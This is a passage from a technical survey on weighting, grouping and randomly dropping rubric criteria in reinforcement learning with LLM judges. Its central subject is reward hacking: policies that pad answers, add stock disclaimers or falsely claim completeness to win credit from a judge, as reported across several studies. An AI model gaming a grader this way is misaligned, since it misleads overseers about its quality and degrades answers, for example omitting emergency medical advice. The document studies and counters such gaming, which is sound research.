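| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |

This agreement is within the range that other studies report between human graders. However, requiring unanimity did not make the panel agree with the experts more than its individual members did, as one would expect if the three models make many of the same errors. GPT-OSS-120B also matched the experts about as well as the panel did, so these figures give little reason to assume that the panel is right when the two disagree.

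GPT-4o-mini is a clearer case, since the panel was four to six points closer to the experts in both fields. But the experts graded only answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, and the panel may be less accurate on the long answers that the policies wrote late in training. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length. Length alone probably doesn't explain the rising exploitation rate, because answers also grew 2.8-fold with GPT-OSS-120B, where the rate didn't rise.

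A second judge can be a weaker check if the grader was trained on its verdicts. Xie and colleagues trained their probes to reproduce GPT-4o's verdicts, then used GPT-4o to evaluate the policies. This evaluation can show where a probe departs from GPT-4o, but not the errors the probe learned from it.

They therefore had members of their team compare 100 pairs of answers from the untrained policy and the one trained with the 1.7B probe, without knowing which was which. The team preferred the trained policy on 72 of them. The team and GPT-4o agreed on 69 of the 72 pairs where neither recorded a tie. These results support the conclusion that the policy improved, but they are weaker evidence about individual criteria, because two graders can agree on which answer is better while disagreeing about why.

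To estimate false credit for individual criteria, experts would need to grade a sample of newly credited criteria from late in the same training run, without seeing any judge's verdict. The sample should include criteria that both judges credited, since the judges don't disagree when they make the same error.

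## Deciding which criteria should lose weight

A criterion that helps the policy outscore a better reference answer may deserve less weight, but it may instead need a stricter judge or clearer wording. A developer can find out in five steps:

1. Have the same judge grade the policy's answer and the reference answer to each question, and split the score gap by criterion.
2. Ask raters which answer is better, without showing them the rubric or telling them who wrote each answer.
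3. Look for types of criteria that favour the policy's answers on questions where the raters preferred the reference.
4. Use an edit test or a second judge to check whether the policy's answers earned that credit.
5. If they did, and the criterion is still a poor sign of quality, lower its weight, divide by the new total, and count the misordered pairs on questions held back from the earlier steps.

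No known study combines these steps into one method. *RubricArmor* (2026), which repairs generated rubrics before training, concludes that earlier work either diagnoses reward hacking or counters it during training, and leaves the rubric's defects in place. Researchers have tested several of the steps separately. Fan and Yoon used edited answers to expose credit given for missing content, Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel to measure false credit, and Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, fitted weights to known outcomes and tested them on held-out pairs. The untested steps are choosing the criteria by comparison with reference answers and retraining a policy after their weights are cut.

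The raters in step 2 must not see the rubric, because they would repeat its mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel reversed its preferences on most medical questions when it saw the rubric. The conflict was mildest in the science run with the stronger training judge, but even there the panel preferred the trained policy only 37.6% of the time when judging without a rubric.

### Finding the criteria

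The raters will prefer the policy's answer on some questions, and the developer needs those questions too. Suppose the raters prefer the reference on 120 questions and the policy's answer on 150. The table shows, for each criterion, the number of questions on which only one of the two answers meets it.

| Criterion | Reference better: only policy meets it | Reference better: only reference meets it | Policy better: only policy meets it | Policy better: only reference meets it |
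|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a clinician | 48 | 12 | 60 | 15 |
| Gives the correct dose | 10 | 40 | 45 | 9 |

The clinician criterion favours the policy's answer by four to one, whichever answer is better. It therefore helps to identify whether the policy wrote an answer but is nearly useless for telling which answer is better. When only one answer meets the criterion, that answer is the better one on 72 of 135 questions (53%), compared with 85 of 104 (82%) for the dose criterion.

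If the developer had looked only at the first 120 questions, a criterion on which the policy had really improved could also have looked suspicious. The other 150 questions help to distinguish real improvement from gaming, because a real improvement should show up mainly where the policy's answer is better.

A sound criterion can still favour the worse answer on a particular question. For example, a policy that explains a treatment thoroughly but gets the dose wrong still deserves credit for the explanation. The developer therefore has to check whether the credit was deserved before changing the criterion's weight.

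### Checking whether the policy earned the credit

If the policy didn't earn the credit, the developer should fix the judge or the criterion's wording before changing its weight. When Wang and colleagues regraded answers that claimed to be correct, they required quoted evidence for content criteria and kept all the original weights.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026), which mainly proposes dropping criteria at random, also defines a simple measure for this check. The "overclaim fraction" is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but a stronger judge from another model family rejects. A developer could calculate it for each type of criterion, although some types cause more disagreement even when nothing is wrong. In *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a framework for grading with rubrics, two judges disagreed on 27.9% of criteria that called for critical analysis and on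 14% to 15% of those about enumeration or depth. The developer should therefore compare a suspicious type's overclaim fraction with the fraction for the same type on the untrained policy's answers, using the same two judges.

A lower weight makes sense if both judges agree that the answers recommend a clinician. In that case the policy has earned the credit, but the table suggests that the recommendation is a poor sign of quality.

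### Choosing the size of the cut

The score gap gives a limit for each misordered pair. In the earlier four-criterion medical example, the policy's answer gained 4 points by stating its limits and recommending a clinician, and lost 3 by omitting emergency advice. If the developer multiplies the first two weights by $s$, the reference scores higher when

$$4s < 3, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s < 0.75.$$

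Halving the weights is therefore enough for this pair. Another pair may require a larger cut, but that cut may misorder a pair in which the policy's answer is better. The developer can try several values of $s$, keep the one that orders the most pairs correctly, and test it on other questions. The test must include both kinds of pair, because if the reference were better in every pair, the developer could pass by cutting the weight of every criterion the policy is good at.

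*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that when marks are graded, equally weighted criteria can contribute unequally to the score, even if the judge correctly separates answers that meet a criterion from answers that don't. Suppose the judge typically gives 0.9 to answers that meet one criterion and 0.1 to answers that don't, but gives 0.6 and 0.4 on another. With equal weights, meeting the first criterion raises the score four times as much as meeting the second. A developer can find how much a criterion counts by multiplying its weight by the typical difference in marks.

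Reducing a criterion's weight can also have less effect in GRPO than in the score. Suppose four rollouts are identical except that one adds the sentence recommending a clinician. That rollout leads by 2/12 when the criterion's weight is 2 and by 0.2/10.2, less than an eighth as much, when the weight is 0.2. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation within the group, so the rollout's advantage is about 1.73 in both cases. Only a weight of zero stops the criterion from reinforcing the sentence in this group.

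The cut does matter when one rollout uses a trick and another does something useful. If one rollout has the two stock statements and another has the emergency advice, the first leads by one point under the original weights. After the developer halves the weights on the stock statements, it trails by one point, and training reinforces the emergency advice. Yao and colleagues used a training algorithm that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a smaller weight would weaken the reinforcement even when the rollouts differ only in the trick.

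Once every rollout contains the stock sentence, lowering the criterion's weight is too late to remove it. The developer would have to restart from a checkpoint saved before the sentence became common, or add a penalty for it.

### Fitting weights to known outcomes

Yao and colleagues used an algorithm to set the weights. They studied coding agents, models that fix software by reading files, editing code and running commands over many turns. A strong model wrote a rubric for each task after comparing successful and failed attempts. The researchers used the rubric to score unfinished attempts, so training didn't have to wait for the final tests.

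The model usually identified useful criteria but gave too much weight to secondary behaviour and too little to the task's central difficulty. Yao and colleagues therefore kept the criteria and the judge's marks fixed and searched for weights that maximised

$$\text{agreement}(w) = \frac{\text{pairs that the rubric score orders correctly}}{\text{pairs with different test results}}$$

For each task, the search changed one weight at a time and kept whichever value gave the best agreement. It could set a weight to zero or to a value between 0.5 and 5, and keep at most six criteria. It also tried replacing a criterion in use with a discarded one. To avoid weights that worked only for one exact set of marks, Yao and colleagues averaged the agreement over 200 copies of the data in which they randomly raised or lowered about a fifth of the marks by one level.

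Fitting the weights to 13,639 pairs raised agreement on 3,410 held-out pairs from 66.41% with the original weights to 72.88%. This is the most direct evidence that changing only the weights can bring a rubric closer to a trusted result.

The held-out pairs weren't fully independent, however, because Yao and colleagues split the data by pair rather than by attempt. If attempt A succeeded and attempts B and C failed, the search might use the pair A–B while the held-out set contains A–C, so A's marks would appear in both. During training, the rubric rewards agreed with the test results on only about 60% to 65% of pairs. Agreement may have been lower than on the held-out pairs partly because of this overlap, partly because the policy changed, and partly because they counted ties as wrong during training. A developer who compares answers with references should split the data by question, so that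 no answer appears in both sets.

The overall agreement rate also doesn't show what kinds of errors remain. Yao and colleagues show that averaging over $B$ groups of rollouts reduces random reward errors by a factor of $\sqrt B$, which would be fourfold for their batches of 16 groups. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that pushes every group in the same direction. A rubric that misorders 10% of pairs, always by favouring answers with a stock disclaimer, could therefore do more damage than one that misorders 25% at random. After changing the weights, a developer should read the pairs that are still misordered and look for something they have in common.

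This kind of fitting lowers a criterion's weight when failed attempts often earn its points, whether the cause is gaming, a careless judge or an irrelevant requirement. To use it on open-ended questions, a developer could replace the test results with blinded preferences between policy and reference answers. Some of the pairs should contain the suspected trick, because the fitted weights can't reflect behaviour that is missing from the data.

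If experts give each answer a total mark as well as verdicts on the criteria, ordinary regression can estimate the weights behind their marks. Rao and Callison-Burch did this for 1,240 student answers to chemistry questions. Their data didn't include the weights, so they inferred them from the teaching assistants' scores by least squares. For three of the four questions, the inferred weights explained at least 98.5% of the variation in scores and clustered near whole numbers. This worked because the assistants had added up points. Experts who judge an answer as a whole will be less consistent, but if a criterion worth 5 points in the rubric adds almost nothing to their marks, the developer has a reason to inspect that criterion.

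### A test before the rubric enters training

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, check the whole rubric before they train on it. Their policy, Qwen3-1.7B, rewrites questions so that a search engine finds better documents. An expert labelled about 100 rewrites according to whether the documents they retrieved answered the question. A language model then graded each rewrite on four criteria:

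| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning of the question | 0.35 |
| Keeps names, dates and other key terms | 0.25 |
| Adds specific terms that help the search | 0.25 |
| Is a clean, single-line query | 0.15 |

Bansal and colleagues use a rubric in training only if it ranks the preferred rewrites above the baseline ones and its scores follow the expert's labels on held-out pairs. Some baseline rewrites copy the question word for word, and others are queries that fail to find the answer.

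The policy was then trained on a blend of the rubric score and a direct measure of search quality. The share of questions with an answer among the top three documents was 71.94% when the reward measured only search quality and between 73.62% and 74.00% when it included the rubric. Two judges that weren't used in training and didn't see the rubric also scored the final answers higher, so the policy probably wasn't just gaming the rubric's judge.

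These results support the rubric more than the test. Bansal and colleagues didn't train on a rubric that had failed the test, and they don't report how closely the scores followed the labels. They also took examples for the judge's instructions from the same 100 labels, which makes the test easier to pass unless they left those examples out of it. Each reported result comes from a single run.

A test of the whole rubric can also miss one bad criterion. If the first three criteria above track quality well, the rubric might rank rewrites correctly even though the fourth rewards something useless. A policy could still learn to exploit the fourth. The developer can test each criterion on its own and then test the rubric with that criterion removed, but this requires many more labelled pairs.

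### Comparing weights with rated importance

A different way to check weights is to ask experts how much each criterion matters. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, borrow a measure from personnel testing. A panel of $N$ experts decides whether each criterion is essential, and a criterion with $n$ votes gets the ratio

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n - N/2}{N/2}$$

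With five experts, four votes give a ratio of 0.6 and two votes give −0.2. Aich and colleagues measure the rank correlation between these ratios and the rubric's weights. A negative correlation means that criteria the panel considers less essential tend to have higher weights.

They applied this to 60 expert-written rubrics for professional and computing tasks. In 12, every criterion received the same ratio, which left 48 to score. The correlation averaged only 0.195 across those 48 and was negative in 10 of them.

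The negative correlations are not enough to conclude that the experts who wrote these ten rubrics got the weights backwards. The panel consisted of five personas played by GPT-5.5, so the finding is a disagreement between human experts and a language model. Some of the negative values may also be due to chance. The reported statistics imply that the correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.30, and a rank correlation over twelve criteria has a standard error of about 0.3 when there is no real relationship. Rubrics of roughly that length would therefore produce some negative values even if their authors had weighted them sensibly.

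Aich and colleagues provide stronger evidence that weights need a separate test. They moved weight from essential to inessential criteria without changing the text. The average correlation fell from 0.19 to −0.52 at the lowest level of damage, but 16 of their 17 other measures of rubric quality didn't change. Someone who checks only whether each criterion is clear and relevant could easily miss the problem.

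Across the 60 rubrics, an answer that failed only the essential criterion with the least weight would keep an average of 95% of the full score. A policy would therefore lose little of its score by failing that requirement if it could earn the other points more easily.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses importance judgements to set the weights. In one of its examples, where all criteria have equal weight, an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France scores lower than a wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing, because the two minor criteria together outweigh factual correctness.

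A language model compares the criteria two at a time and says which matters more for the question. It sees each pair in both orders, and the pair counts as a tie if the order changes its choice. Yang and colleagues enter the results in a matrix, using a fixed ratio such as 2 for "more important". Suppose criterion A beats B and C, and B beats C:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

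The weights come from the matrix's principal eigenvector, the positive weights whose proportions stay the same when multiplied by the matrix. Here they are about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20. They don't match every ratio in the matrix exactly because the ratios are inconsistent. If A counts twice as much as B, and B twice as much as C, then A should count four times as much as C, but the matrix has a different ratio. The method measures this inconsistency and has the model reconsider its choices if the inconsistency is too large.

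Yang and colleagues tested the weights on pairs of answers with known preferences. Every method used the same criteria and verdicts, so only the weights differed. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of three of the methods ordered correctly.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Correlation-based weights | Importance comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1 | 78.0 | 79.5 |
| ResearchQA | 58.3 | 61.0 | 61.2 |
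| JudgeBench | 76.2 | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0 | 76.0 | 76.9 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0 | 74.4 | 76.2 |

The gains over equal weights are 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points. They may be slightly inflated, because Yang and colleagues chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark. However, every ratio of 2 or more that they tried beat the correlation-based method on average over four of the benchmarks.

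Policies trained with these weights also did better. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, the length-corrected win rate for Qwen3-4B was 42.1% before training, 43.7% after training with equal weights and 46.4% with the importance weights. The improvement was larger for Qwen2.5-3B, which rose from 16.7% to 19.1% with equal weights and to 23.5% with the importance weights.

The correlation-based method in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to agree, so that several versions of the same requirement don't count several times. This would help if one stock sentence met two criteria. It could backfire if a trick affected only one criterion. The policy would then meet that criterion whatever the quality of the rest of the answer, so the criterion's verdicts would correlate less with the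 others and the method would tend to give it more weight.

*From Structure to Validity* (2026) tested the same correlation-based scheme and found no consistent benefit. It concludes that the design of the criteria matters more than how a grader combines the verdicts. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues started from equal weights, whereas *From Structure to Validity* started from importance scores of 1 to 5, which may already have provided most of the benefit. Neither comparison separately measured the effect on answers from a policy that had learned to game its grader, where changing a weight could make a much larger difference.

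Importance ratings come from the question and the rubric, so they don't detect false credit, and an honest policy would get the same weights as one that games the judge. Weighting by importance can reduce the reward for tricks that meet minor criteria, such as friendly closings. But "explains why the first correction is only partial" is an important criterion, and if the judge credits answers that omit the explanation, giving it more weight increases the reward for the error. Yang and colleagues also warn that in specialised fields such as healthcare, the model may lack the knowledge to rate which criteria matter.

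### Why spread among rollouts is not a test of gaming

Several methods change the weights during training according to how the current rollouts differ, so that learning focuses on the criteria that still distinguish them. Yazdani and colleagues describe two of them. DIVA, by Cook and colleagues, weights each criterion by the variance of its scores across the answers. POW3R, by Tyagi and colleagues, starts from human weights and rescales them according to the contrast between rollouts.

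*RuACT* includes a simplified method based on POW3R. If a share $p$ of the rollouts meets a criterion, its weight is multiplied by

$$1 + 4\eta\,p(1-p)$$

with $\eta = 0.5$. The term $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no verdict.

| Share of rollouts that meet the criterion | Variance | Weight multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 1.18 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 1.10 |
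| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

If half the rollouts earn one criterion's points with a stock phrase and 95% genuinely meet another criterion, the multiplier raises the first criterion's weight by 50% and the second's by about 10%. If the weights were proportional to the variance alone, the first criterion would count more than five times as much as the second. The first criterion's multiplier also rises as the trick spreads from 10% to 50% of rollouts, which is when the developer would most want to stop it.

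This is an inference from the formulas. No known study has tested these methods on a criterion that researchers knew the policy was gaming. An environment like CHERRL, where experimenters add a known bias to the judge, would be a good place for such a test.

Suppose two criteria have identical verdicts on every rollout. Half the answers meet the first because they contain a useful warning, and the same half meet the second because they contain an empty claim. Any method that uses only those verdicts, whatever its formula, has to treat the two criteria alike. To tell them apart, it needs other information, such as a reference answer, a second judge or a known outcome.

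Other rules have the same limitation. *CompoWorld* (2026), a paper on training environments for agents, gives more weight to criteria that fewer rollouts meet, in proportion to

$$\lambda + (1-p)$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant that keeps some weight on every criterion. This helps the policy work on unfinished requirements, but it would also favour a new trick when only a few rollouts use it. The survey in *MatrixReward* (2026) lists further methods that respond to variation in rewards, to objectives the policy has already mastered, or to stalled progress. All of these describe how training is going and don't show whether the policy deserved the credit.

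*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) targets rubric gaming, which it treats as an imbalance between dimensions of quality. It scores each dimension separately and rescales the scores to the same spread within a group, so that a dimension with many heavily weighted criteria can't dominate. This should help if the policy neglects safety to earn points for detail. But if a trick raises one rollout's score in a dimension where the other 15 rollouts tie, the rescaling puts that rollout almost 3.9 standard deviations above the group's mean, however small the original difference was.

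### Item response theory

Yazdani and colleagues use more information than the spread of a single criterion. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, assumes that every criterion in a rubric measures the same underlying quality $z$. The probability that an answer meets criterion $j$ is

$$P_j(z) = \Phi\bigl(a_j(z-b_j)\bigr)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the probability rises with quality. A network predicts both numbers from the question and the criterion's text, and updates its predictions as training goes on. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains an answer's whole pattern of verdicts, combined with a prior assumption that extreme values are rare.

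Two answers that meet the same number of equally weighted criteria can therefore receive different rewards. In a simpler version with a logistic curve, the method ranks answers by the sum of the discriminations $a_j$ of the criteria they meet, so discrimination acts as the weight. A criterion has high discrimination when answers that meet it also tend to meet the others.

This could expose some tricks. If the policy adds a disclaimer to good and bad answers alike, the disclaimer criterion should get low discrimination and lose influence. But if a claim that the answer is complete leads the judge to credit several criteria at once, those verdicts will rise and fall together. The model may then treat the trick as quality and reward it more. Yazdani and colleagues didn't test either case.

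Their own results also suggest that discrimination adds little. When they predicted a missing verdict from the others, the model scored 79.5% on a measure where guessing gives 50%. A version in which every criterion had the same discrimination scored 79.4%.

With Qwen3.5-4B, the method raised the average share of criteria met by 1.7 percentage points over ordinary GRPO across four datasets. On the hard and very hard criteria in two of those datasets, the gain was 2.8 to 5.6 points. Each condition had only one training run. The share of criteria met is also a poor test of resistance to gaming, because it rises when the judge gives false credit.

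The method's clearest practical benefit is that it needs fewer verdicts from the judge. It estimates how much information each verdict would add, has the judge check the most informative criteria first, and can skip the rest. Policies trained this way with half the usual number of verdicts met nearly the same share of criteria as policies trained with ordinary GRPO and full judging. This selection could be a drawback for an audit. A criterion at the 50% level provides about 2.8 times as much information as an equally discriminating one at the 95% level, so the judge may skip criteria that nearly all rollouts pass, including any they pass through a trick.

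### When a cut would do harm

The most common danger is a small sample. Out of 100 questions, raters might prefer the reference on 40, and the reference and the policy's answer might score differently on a particular criterion in only 12 of those. Even if the criterion favoured the policy in 9 of the 12, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 15% of the time.

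A developer can limit the damage by moving each weight only as far as the evidence justifies:

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{n\,w_{\text{fitted}} + n_0\,w_{\text{old}}}{n + n_0}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions on which the two answers differ, and $n_0$ reflects how much the developer trusts the original weight. Suppose the original weight is 2, the data suggest a weight of 0, and $n_0$ is 30. The weight then falls to 1.43 if $n$ is 12 and to 0.4 if $n$ is 120.

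Cuts also make the score noisier. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) shows that if the judge's errors are independent and equally large on every criterion, a rubric reduces noise as if it had

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\bigl(\sum_j w_j\bigr)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

equally weighted criteria. The four-criterion medical rubric, with weights of 5, 3, 2 and 2, has an effective number of 3.4. Halving the last two weights reduces it to 2.8 and increases the variance of the noise by 23%. That may be a fair price for removing a bad incentive, but a long series of cuts could leave the reward dependent on a few verdicts.

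A worse mistake would be to remove a safety requirement because the reference omitted it. Suppose an expert's answer is clear and accurate but doesn't say when to seek emergency care, while the policy's answer does. The raters might still prefer the expert's answer overall. The emergency criterion would then be among those on which the policy scored higher, and an automatic rule would lower the criterion's weight. If the rule cut the weight from 3 to 1 in the four-criterion rubric, an answer that omitted the advice would lose 10% of the points instead of 25%.

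Developers can exclude safety criteria from automatic cuts and have an expert decide each case. *RUBAS* (2026), on safety training for agents, offers some evidence that this would do little harm. It compared fixed weights for its rubric dimensions with weights a judge generated for each task. For three models, fixed weights improved the safety score by 0.1 to 3.0 points and changed usefulness by at most one point in either direction. The study didn't test weights based on reference answers, but its results give no reason to think safety weights need to change from task to task.

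Lowering a criterion's weight can also penalise real improvement. Suppose the policy learns to ask about allergies before recommending a drug, and the references rarely do. A criterion that rewards asking will increasingly favour the policy, and a developer who keeps lowering its weight will teach the policy that asking no longer matters. Before each round of cuts, raters should compare new policy answers with the references. If they now prefer the policy's answers because of the allergy question, the criterion should keep its weight.

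## Dropping, grouping and rewriting criteria

Lowering a criterion's weight is the wrong fix if the criterion matters. The bicarbonate rubric rightly requires an explanation of why the first correction is only partial. If the judge credits answers that omit this explanation, a lower weight reduces the false reward and the reward for actually explaining by the same proportion. Loosely worded criteria raise the same problem, which is why Fan and Yoon rewrote them.

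A rubric can also fail when every criterion is sound and every verdict is correct, because the policy can miss the most important requirement and make up the points by meeting several easy ones.

### Easy points for a missed decision

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes this trade to the weighted sum. A correct decision about whether a patient needs emergency care may carry the same weight as a reminder to drink water. A small model can produce the reminder almost every time but often gets the decision wrong, so it can earn points more easily by including the reminder.

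The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with about 30 criteria each and scored it on HealthBench in two ways. "Coverage" is the score under the criteria written for each conversation. "Appropriateness" is the score under a separate set of consensus criteria from physicians, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote a 10,900-character reply and failed both physician criteria for the case.

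The study found the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how the reward changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | Groups rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
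| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer that loses its key recommendation and gains one extra medical term comes out ahead.

The other two columns come from the study's alternative, ProRubric. A language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, such as ruling out danger and deciding where to send the patient. An answer earns a group's points only if it complies with every criterion in the group:

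$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{j \in k} q_j}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, and $q_j$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $j$. For a fault criterion, that means the fault is absent.

Suppose a policy meets three equally weighted criteria 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. Under a weighted sum, a small improvement on any of them raises the expected reward by the same amount. If the criteria are instead grouped, so that the policy is rewarded only when it meets all three, and they are independent, the increase is proportional to the chance that it meets the other two. That chance is 0.10 for the 90% criterion and 0.45 for the 20% criterion, so the same improvement raises the expected reward 4.5 times as much on the hardest criterion as on the easiest.

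ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a "failure clause", a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. The judge uses the description to give one verdict for the whole group.

The study trained three policies with each reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
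| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with revised weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

The study tested reweighting fairly directly, and appropriateness didn't improve. It tripled the weight of critical criteria, set the weight of formatting and duplicate criteria to zero, and gave a negative weight to criteria that required needless tests. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have gone from 13.5% of the points to about 38%.

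One likely reason is that no criterion penalised burying the decision under unrequested advice, and no set of weights can make up for a missing criterion. Appropriateness under the weighted sum rose to 34.2 when the study added a criterion for staying on the question and suiting the person asking. That criterion is close to what the test measures, so some improvement was to be expected. The revised weights also came from labels on the criteria, and weights fitted to pairs of better and worse answers might have helped more.

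Partial credit and a single mark for the whole rubric both worked about as well as all-or-nothing grading, so these results don't show that all-or-nothing grading is necessary. None of the better rewards adds up separate verdicts on 30 criteria. They therefore give a developer less detail, because the score gap between a policy answer and a reference answer splits into at most five parts. The developer can recover the detail by having a judge grade the original criteria separately, for auditing only.

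Grouping also increases the effect of a wrong verdict on the score. In the four-criterion medical example, the reference answer gave emergency advice but got no credit for recommending a clinician, and it lost by 8 points to 9. If a developer put those two criteria in one group worth 5 points, neither answer would earn the group, and the reference would lose by a wider margin, 5 to 7. If the judge counted sending someone to hospital as recommending a clinician, the reference would win by 10 to 7. False credit also has a larger effect, since one false verdict can complete a group and earn all of its points. It is worth checking a grouping against trusted pairs of answers before training on it.

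ProRubric reduced the damage in medicine, but much of it remained. The policy trained with it scored 17 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model, and its answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training and 11,700 under the weighted sum. Points still add up across groups, so extra material still raises the score. Two judge models that saw no rubric disagreed about whether training had helped. Excluding ties, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric policy to the untrained model in about two thirds of comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 80%.

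The benefit of grouping alone also depends on the field. On a general measure of appropriateness, training on the weighted sum lowered the score by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. ProRubric did better than the weighted sum in all four fields. In science, however, grouping the original criteria recovered only about 3 points, while grouping and rewriting them recovered 7.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave all these scores. Its agreement with physicians (0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement) was slightly lower than physicians' agreement with one another (0.65).

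### Dropping criteria at random

A developer who can't tell which criteria the policy is gaming can make all of them less reliable targets. At each training step, *Rubric Dropout* removes a random share of each rubric's criteria, typically 30% or 50%, but always keeps at least three, and computes the reward from the rest. It scores all rollouts for a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. The judge grades the full rubric in one call anyway, so the method requires no extra judging.

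Suppose a step drops each criterion independently with probability $f$. Let $\delta_{ij}$ be rollout $i$'s verdict on criterion $j$ minus the group's average verdict. The rollout's lead over the group, in points, then has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_j w_j\,\delta_{ij}, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\,\delta_{ij}^2$$

The mean shrinks by the same factor for every rollout, so any benefit must come from the variance. With $f = 0.5$, a rollout that leads by 6 points on one criterion and a rollout that leads by 1 point on each of six criteria both lead by 3 points on average. The standard deviation of the lead is 3 points for the first rollout and about 1.2 for the second.

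GRPO widens this difference because it divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of a lead when nothing else separates the rollouts. The one-criterion lead then produces the full advantage on half the steps and none on the others, while the broad lead produces it on 63 steps out of 64. So dropout should weaken a trick that satisfies a single criterion, but it should do little against a claim of completeness that fools the judge on many criteria, because such a claim affects the score in the same way as a broad improvement.

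*Rubric Dropout* tested the method on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. It trained medical policies on RubricHub-Medical and tested them on HealthBench-Hard. It trained science policies on RubricHub-Science and tested them on 368 held-out questions from ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the same test answers.

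The study tracked the second judge's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, the overclaim fraction, and the reward on the training questions under the full rubric. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the second judge rejects. The table gives averages, in percent, for the 8B model over steps 400 to 600.

| Run | Second judge's score | Gap between judges | Overclaim fraction | Training reward |
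|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, no dropout | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medical, 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
| Medical, 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science, no dropout | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science, 30% | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 | 96.3 |
| Science, 50% | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

Across the three model sizes, the second judge's score rose by 2.1 to 7.0 points in science and by 0 to 3.0 points in medicine. The training reward barely changed, while the overclaim fraction fell in all twelve comparisons. The gap between judges narrowed in ten of them but widened for the smallest medical model at both dropout rates.

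The medical gains may be mostly noise. Every setting had only one training run except the 4B medical model at 50% dropout, whose two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The science gains are larger and more consistent.

Dropout mainly slowed a decline that had already started. In science, the 8B model's score peaked at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with 50% dropout, then fell by 21.5 and 16.4 points respectively. A developer who can run regular checks with a second judge would do better to stop a run without dropout near its peak than to continue to step 600 with dropout. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't check often enough to find the peak. Its advantage persisted when the 8B runs were extended to two full passes through the data.

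Near-duplicate criteria weaken the effect of dropout. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, both are missing on only a quarter of the steps. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together, so both are missing half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain came from the 4B medical model, where each method had two runs and the study compared only the later ones. Averaging both runs for each method reduces that gain to about 0.9. Grouping by wording can also miss overlap, since one stock sentence can satisfy both "states its limits" and "recommends a clinician".

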